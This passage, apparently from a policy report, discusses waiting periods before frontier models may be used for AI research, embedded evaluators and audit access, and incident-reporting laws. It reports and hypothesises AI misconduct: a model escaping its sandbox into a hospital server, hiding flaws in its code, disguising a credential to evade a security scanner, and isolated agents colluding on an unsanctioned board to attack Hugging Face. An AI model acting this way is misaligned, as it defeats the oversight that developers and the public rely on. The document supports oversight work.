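In the later rows, the waiting period limits how much each model can speed up work on the next. Under the 60-day rule, engineers finish Heron 5 on day 367, six days before they may use Heron 4 for research, so Heron 4 contributes nothing to it. No model can help with research during its first 60 days, however fast that research becomes.

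As long as each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, the time lost per model is *w* × (1 − 1/*k*), where *w* is the wait and *k* is how many times faster the new model makes research. With a 60-day wait, the developer loses 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and about five and a half if it adds 10%. Dividing progress into smaller steps makes little difference. Replacing one 1.5-fold step with two equal smaller ones would raise the total loss from 20 days to 22.

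The value of *k* depends on what limits research. If researchers mostly lack computing power for experiments, a cleverer model helps them less and the wait has little effect. The AI Futures Project points out that its own version of the rule has the largest effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate rapidly have less reason to object.

The real takeoff model has more inputs. Ron Bodkin, who adapted a recent version in *AI Takeoff* (2026), describes two important ones. One is computing power, which grows by about 180% a year regardless of how research goes. The other is research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. It improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, enough to turn an average researcher into roughly the best of 740.

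Bodkin doubts that every part of research taste will improve so quickly. A model can practise picking ideas that still work in a large training run, because the run shows whether it was right. It is much harder to train a model to judge whether a better score reflects anything valuable. When he lowered the rate of improvement for the second skill from three standard deviations to half of one, the projected date at which AI outperforms top experts at almost everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

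That 20-month shift is nearly five times as long as the delay from a 60-day wait. The 126-day estimate is not a precise forecast, but the finding that the wait causes a delay of months rather than years looks more secure. If progress is slower than the takeoff model assumes, a 60-day-old AI model will probably be even closer in capability to the newest one, and the wait will cause less delay.

Amodei had written in September of gaining an extra year or two, and four months is about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock's two results also suggest diminishing returns, since each day of waiting brings 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. Even at 2.1, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice Amodei's maximum. The AI Futures Project's suggestion of nine months comes closer, as it would delay Heron 6 by about 294 days in the Heron example.

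Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two. Their simulation supports a narrower claim, because it covers the waiting period but not the tests in his plan that could block a model altogether. But if most models pass those tests, the waiting period would have to provide much of the extra time, and it is too short for that.

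The law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months in raw capability, so a four-month delay could erase the lead if the low estimate is right. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the United States could wait 60 days without losing its lead, though a wait long enough to gain a year might use it up.

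### Is a fixed wait a conditional pause?

A fixed waiting period starts when a frontier model is completed and bars the use of that model for AI research until the period ends. The model does not have to pass a test. Suppose the wait is 60 days, and on day 50 testers discover that Heron hides flaws in the code it writes. If the wait is the only rule, the developer can start using Heron to build its successor ten days later. The wait is therefore a fixed-term pause, like the six months in the 2023 letter, except that it stops only one activity and starts again with each new model.

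Another part of Amodei's plan might fill this gap. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to assess a model's risks before using it internally. The effect of this requirement would depend largely on whether a bad assessment would keep the model out of research or the company would only have to write one.

The power to extend the wait brings it closer to a conditional pause, because the agency must judge whether the wait should continue. But the default is still to resume, so the wait will run out if the agency is short of staff or receives the test results on day 58. The law would also have to state which findings justify an extension and what the developer must show to end it. Without an exit condition, repeated extensions could become an indefinite pause for one company. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video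 start-up Argil, made a related complaint when the essay appeared. According to Freedom Bunker, he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure and said Amodei had much to say about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

Wang's proposal allows the wait to be either a number of days or a condition, and she prefers a number of days. With a fixed wait, an auditor can check the date without judging any evidence, and a company gains nothing by rushing its tests. Lawmakers could keep those advantages by requiring both, so that the wait ends after 60 days or when Heron passes its gate, whichever is later.

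### Thresholds for automated research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would delay restrictions until automated AI research became dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify the level at which this research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies exceeded that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

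If Heron's developer crossed the threshold, for example, it might take chips from agents that design new training methods and use those chips to improve monitoring and serve hospitals. Its researchers would stay busy, and its customers might get better service. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every frontier model from the day the law takes effect, however well or poorly the model does research.

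Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might do it badly. They therefore want any policy to meet five criteria:

- It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or useful anyway, if automated research never becomes dangerous.
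- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

A 60-day wait does fairly well on the third and fourth of these if every company has to observe it, but it is less targeted than the Institute's plan.

The weak point of that plan is the information it needs. The Institute says that most of the best evidence about automated research stays inside companies, and that its strategy will be impossible without preparation. Yet it recommends against a legal duty to publish how far each company has automated its research, and would reserve such duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave. The government might then have to rely on voluntary disclosures to determine whether companies had crossed the threshold. A bill introduced in June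 2026 would help a little by requiring reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially accelerate AI research.

Developers could combine the two approaches by using a 14-day waiting period now and a much longer one after crossing a threshold. Most of the delay would then come when extra time is most valuable.

### What counts as AI research

Both approaches depend on separating dangerous research from other work, but the same work often belongs in both categories. Suppose Heron builds a set of programming tasks that catch models cheating. That is safety work, but training the next model on those tasks would also make it a better programmer. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and notes that a regulator knows much less about the research than the company does. The project would still like to exempt testing,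 safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

A company could also get research help indirectly. If it released Heron to the public on day 10, an outside contractor could use Heron to generate training data and sell it to the company. A competitor could use Heron for its own research while Heron's developer was still waiting. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar every developer from using any recent frontier model for AI research, including models made by others.

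The company and the regulator may also disagree about which models the wait covers, because "advances the frontier" could mean a higher score on one benchmark or on all of them. Under Wang's proposal, the rule covers a family of models as soon as any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below an absolute minimum level of capability are exempt. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty.

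Wang would start the waiting period when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The developer cannot swap in a different model without changing the hash. Even a small repair on day 50 would produce new weights and start another wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

She considered blocking the training of the next version as well, but decided against it because developers would have a reason to save fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate while they waited.

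A hash cannot show whether anyone used the weights during the wait. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, an auditor would have to read what Heron did for the research staff and decide whether each task helped to build its successor. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. Mowshowitz is less hopeful about outside checks in general, because companies have been reluctant to give evaluators all the access the companies promised. Wang's rule would be easier to enforce because it bans every internal use except safety testing. The auditor would mainly need reliable records of who had run the model, although the company's accountants and lawyers would also be unable to use Heron until the wait was over.

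## Giving independent auditors access to the evidence

If only the developer can check a condition, nobody else can rely on it. Suppose Heron's developer announces that it stopped training after the escape, ran 3,000 tests without another escape and has now resumed. From the announcement alone, outsiders can't tell whether training stopped, whether the tests resembled real work, or whether someone dropped a failed run from the count. A competitor that had promised to pause for as long as Heron's developer did would not know when its own promise ended.

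An outside auditor can fix this if they see evidence relevant to the claim. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and evaluators argued mostly about how much of that evidence outsiders should see.

### Four kinds of access

A model's answers are the easiest evidence to give an auditor. Under black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out the limits of this approach. If Heron refuses 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, the auditor learns that those 10,000 wordings failed but not whether a cleverer one would work.

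Access to the model's internals and training data, often called white-box access, allows much stronger tests. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or retrain Heron briefly to see whether it still contains dangerous knowledge that its refusals hide. An auditor can also see from the training records which behaviour the company rewarded. Some arrangements fall in between. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning through a programming interface, but did not get the weights.

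Logs and incident records show what a system has done inside the company, and staff can explain what those records leave out. For example, a log might show that a monitor was off for a weekend, but only an engineer could tell the auditor that a manager had ordered it turned off to save computing power.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing came too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which would have shown up in Claude's answers.

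How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Least access that could verify it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The filter blocks misuse" | The deployed system, a version without the filter, and permission to attack both | If a request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the filter stopped it or the model lacked the ability |
| "Training did not reward deception" | Training tasks, rewards and saved versions of the model | A finished model may behave well only because it recognises the test |
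| "No serious incident was left out" | Raw logs, security alerts and private interviews | A company's own list cannot reveal what is missing from it |
| "The paused run has stopped" | Records of chip use at every site, job schedules and dates of saved weights | The company could move the run to another data centre |
| "Nobody used the model for research during the wait" | Records of who ran it and what they asked it to do | A hash shows only that the weights stayed the same |
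| "Managers considered the safety team's objections" | Decision records and private interviews | A written policy does not show what people did |

The claim about incidents is especially hard to check. Auditors who trace entries from the company's list back to the logs can catch false descriptions but not missing incidents. To find those, they have to choose sessions from the raw logs themselves and check whether any incidents in them are on the list.

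A paused training run leaves more physical evidence. Training on 50,000 chips uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day, so after a pause the company's records should show those hours as idle or used by other named jobs. An auditor can ask what each large job was for and inspect its output.

Some claims need a more intrusive audit than others. Black-box tests and a short summary may be enough for a minor update to a well-understood model, while a new frontier model would justify access to its weights and full documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A rule for a conditional pause could specify the level it requires, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of black-box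 testing to a year inside the company.

### METR moves into Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. He wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. He considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on the same day.

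Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

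Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds details of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

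These terms are probably better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and one of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

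### Measuring Anthropic's pace from the inside

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is the best available example of what deep access can reveal, although it came from a separate project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the work began well before the embedded evaluators arrived. METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October.

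METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

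According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9 in the benchmark figure, we get 0.72, so AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

Employees gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. The two figures can also be reconciled. Suppose half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The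 project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR got a higher figure than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because its access let it include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to believe when the internal models are included.

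The speed-up may be smaller than it appears, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

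Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's roughly 15 interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

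The published finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down, but it will also have pleased some investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. METR's May review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report is a better sign of its independence (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

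The November work also bears on what would trigger a pause. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it, though this was her own reading and not a finding of the report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis of where it stood. If a pause depended on that threshold, Anthropic would be deciding whether its own trigger had occurred, while an outsider with access to much of the same data had publicly suggested that it had.

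### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies and evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; approved staff only |
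| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Some of this access is substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on each project's needs. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Apollo can test whether training encouraged subversion, whether hard tests provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. An evaluator with only the released model could do very little of this work.

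Apollo's rules on interviews are much tighter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who wanted to report that her manager hid a failure would therefore have to let the company know she was talking. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another.

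Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor failed for three days. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. If it found no record and OpenAI refused to confirm the failure, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

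Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff before they start.

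### Does the access match the promise?

Writing about Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz said the companies were doing good things but not providing the full employee-like access they had promised, because they had to protect intellectual property and the arrangements were expensive and annoying. The published terms support his criticism of OpenAI. An ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking anyone first. Amodei also described access as ongoing, but Apollo's project lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, though Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one in early 2027.

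The limits on what the projects are meant to check may matter more than the limits on evaluators' access. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause in training, Apollo might discover by chance that a run was still going, but no evaluator would be responsible for checking.

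Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all. The three had worked closely with outside investigators and knew how OpenAI handled such requests, though they may well have a grievance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, reporting that OpenAI often approves the members of each team. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms quoted in the article come from OpenAI and the evaluators.

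OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Starting small is reasonable when nobody has run such a programme before. But Altman pledged employee-level access in September, and a pilot doesn't meet that pledge.

Mowshowitz's claim is weaker for Anthropic. METR's six staff there have nearly the access Amodei promised, except to the architecture. The main shortfall is that only METR has access on these terms. If two well-informed evaluators disagreed, outsiders could see how far a conclusion depends on judgement, but no other evaluator currently sees enough of Anthropic to disagree with METR.

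### Who pays, chooses, dismisses and publishes

An auditor with excellent access may still be too dependent on the company to use it well. According to Clubic, Anthropic's criteria for auditors are expertise, deep access, freedom to publish, and independence, which means no shares in the company and no financial or operational reliance on it.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does not clearly meet that last criterion. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture far more than the audit fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

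Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises the same doubt about independence. Its staff will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which is useful, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer.

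Non-profits also depend on the companies, though less directly. Anthropic expects the non-profits it is talking to about pilots to use their own funding, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models) for its work. METR could probably replace the tokens, but it could not replace the access, and an evaluator that annoys one company may find others reluctant to give it access.

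The companies also choose their evaluators, and because the programmes are voluntary, they can replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one by letting a four-month contract expire. Longer contracts would help, as would requiring a company that ends an audit early to publish its reasons and let the auditor respond.

Some agreements have loosened companies' control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's June report on Sol. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that for an earlier METR report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Anthropic's terms for the embedded team go further and limit redactions to agreed categories. But a company with a broad right to redact can still remove a lot, as the November report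 shows.

The simplest arrangement would be for a regulator to collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign an auditor to each and decide when to replace one. The auditor would answer to the regulator, and the developer would control only a short list of redactions. A developer could still be uncooperative, but it could no longer get a better report by choosing a friendlier auditor.

### Audits required by law

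Amodei wants federal legislation to include both independent audits and embedded evaluators, and argues that any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier developers. Under California's AB 1405, auditors would enrol in a public registry, where people could also report misconduct.

If the law required audits, a developer could not avoid one by refusing to invite auditors, as it can under any voluntary scheme. But if the law required only "an independent assessment", Heron's developer could hire a firm to send the model questions for a week. To make audits useful, the law would have to list the claims that auditors must check, the records they may demand and the penalty for withholding those records.

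A registry makes it easier to see which auditors are working and whether anyone has complained about them. It can't establish that an auditor is competent unless the state also sets a standard for entry, which is difficult when auditing methods change every few months. A registry would be more useful if a regulator used it to assign auditors, since a company that chooses its own can still pick the most lenient one on the list.

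Mowshowitz supports audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer. For a conditional pause, the question of who decides is harder, because a law could give auditors full access and still leave the company free to resume after a bad report.

### Secrets, security and a shortage of people

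Companies' strongest objection concerns trade secrets. Details of how a model works or what made training faster can be worth billions, and they are often relevant to the model's risks. McCandlish's concern about handing others a roadmap is also about safety, since a leaked method could speed up a less careful developer.

This is a good reason to limit what the public sees, but a much weaker one for limiting what the auditor sees. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer, then told readers whether the redactions and the stated reasons for them seemed justified. Readers could therefore rely on METR's judgment of the redactions as well as Anthropic's. A conditional pause could go further by sending the full report to a regulator bound by secrecy, so that whoever decides whether training may resume can see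 the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

Each additional person with access adds a risk of theft, which companies already manage with their own employees. METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. OpenAI provides a secure environment on its premises. Auditors can also run many tests on the weights without being able to copy them. Six people under those restrictions probably add little to the risk a company already faces from a large workforce.

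A subtler problem is capture, in which auditors gradually come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. Embedded evaluators eat lunch with those people, rely on them for explanations and may hope to work for them. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address job offers but don't prevent friendships. The same problem arises with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cites these examiners as a precedent but admits the comparison is imperfect. Regulators assign teams of examiners to large banks and rotate them so that nobody stays with one bank for too long.

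Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses that comparison to criticise Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its effort keeping up with the paperwork, and would judge the programme by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models improve. Others quoted in the article are more enthusiastic, but none of them disputes his point about the team's size.

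A small team can still check a claim about ordinary behaviour by reading a random sample of records, but it can't check a claim that something almost never happens. Suppose each of the six reads 20 long session records a day, 120 in total. In two and a half days they could read 300 chosen at random, which, if all were clean, would support the same 1% limit as Heron's 300 clean test runs. To support a limit of one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean records, which would take them about ten years of working days to read.

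AI agents can read the records that human auditors don't have time to read, though not yet reliably. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Auditors can use such agents to flag suspicious records, as long as people also read a random sample of the records the agents did not flag.

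Training more auditors takes years. The quickest source of additional staff is the big consulting firms, which have thousands of employees but often do other business with AI companies. A regulator might have to accept some of these firms as auditors at first. It could give them the more routine work of checking chip records and access logs, and reserve the most contentious claims, such as whether a company has left out an incident, for evaluators with no business ties to AI companies.

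## Reporting serious incidents

An auditor who samples records every few months may learn of an escape long after it happened, whereas a duty to report requires the developer to tell somebody within days of noticing it. Suppose Heron gets out of its sandbox and enters a supplier's server. If the company's pause rule names an escape as its trigger, the report starts the pause and gives the outside judge a date from which to check that work stopped. The escape also shows that the sandbox can fail despite having passed its tests, so the company should reopen every decision that relied on the sandbox. Any other developers using the same sandbox software need to hear about the flaw before their own models exploit it.

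The laws enacted by the end of 2026 would produce few such reports, mainly because most of their definitions of a serious incident depend on how much damage an event did.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event that does harm, such as Heron deleting a customer's files. In a near miss, something goes wrong but luck or a quick reaction prevents the harm, as when Heron issues the command to delete the files and an engineer stops it in time. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but hasn't yet, such as Heron holding a password it doesn't need.

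The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses only two of these terms. It calls an event that leads to harm an AI incident and one that could plausibly lead to harm an AI hazard, so near misses count as hazards. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align EU incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

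A harder case is an agent that enters an outside system and does no damage. Suppose Heron gets stuck on a task, guesses a password, enters a hospital's server, looks through the folder names and leaves. This is a near miss if judged by the harm to patients. The hospital would probably call it an incident, since its staff would have to check whether anything is missing or altered.

Heron's sandbox failed, and Heron exceeded the limits of its task, whatever the server held. The amount of damage depends largely on what happened to be there, so a rule for conditional pauses should define its trigger by the control that failed and use the damage to decide how urgently to respond.

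### What the three laws require

California takes nearly the opposite approach. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
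- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception by a model is the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

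OpenAI's long-running model came close to the last category when it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. But under SB 53, the company is the first to judge whether this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Theft is a clearer gap, because the developer would not have to report it if a foreign intelligence service copied Heron's weights and nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also includes theft of weights that damages property.

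New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. An earlier Senate version was much broader and came much closer to what a conditional pause needs. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of weights, the critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

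The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, lists four: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm says industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined. The accompanying code of practice also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it can cover an attack that hurts nobody.

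The table applies these definitions to several versions of the Heron case.

| Event | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Earlier RAISE version | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron enters a hospital server and leaves | No | Yes, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Perhaps, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Heron first deceives its developer's monitor | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition as above | Perhaps |
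| Heron copies patient records | No | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |
| Heron gets out of control and injures a patient | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the injury is serious |
| A spy steals Heron's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |

The laws also differ in their deadlines, recipients and penalties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
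|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for other harms |
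| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Code: every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Internal use | Included | Included | Included, on the wording of a recital |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish the reports |
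| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The EU figures come from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days for model developers. Under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they should report "without undue delay" when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and that wording is broad enough to cover internal use. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, *Article 73* of the Act sets separate deadlines, including a maximum of 10 days when a person dies.

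The code is voluntary. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

New York's 72-hour deadline looks far stricter than California's 15 days, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the difference a marked departure. When the period starts may matter as much as its length. California's begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could investigate a strange log entry for three weeks before deciding that it had discovered one. In New York, the company only has to know enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code is similar. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a reasonable suspicion about the model's role is enough.

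A California report can also be very short. It must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. New York requires the same. Under the EU code, a report should cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. The Commission published a form for this in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A short statement would be of little use to a judge deciding whether Heron should stay paused, but the judge could use a root cause to choose the exit test.

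### The incidents of 2026

On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August. (The "nearly two weeks" given by Sanders's office may count from an earlier step in the escape.)

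METR published its own findings the same day. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Every developer that runs many agents side by side had reason to want that information in July, because most of them also rely on isolation as a safeguard.

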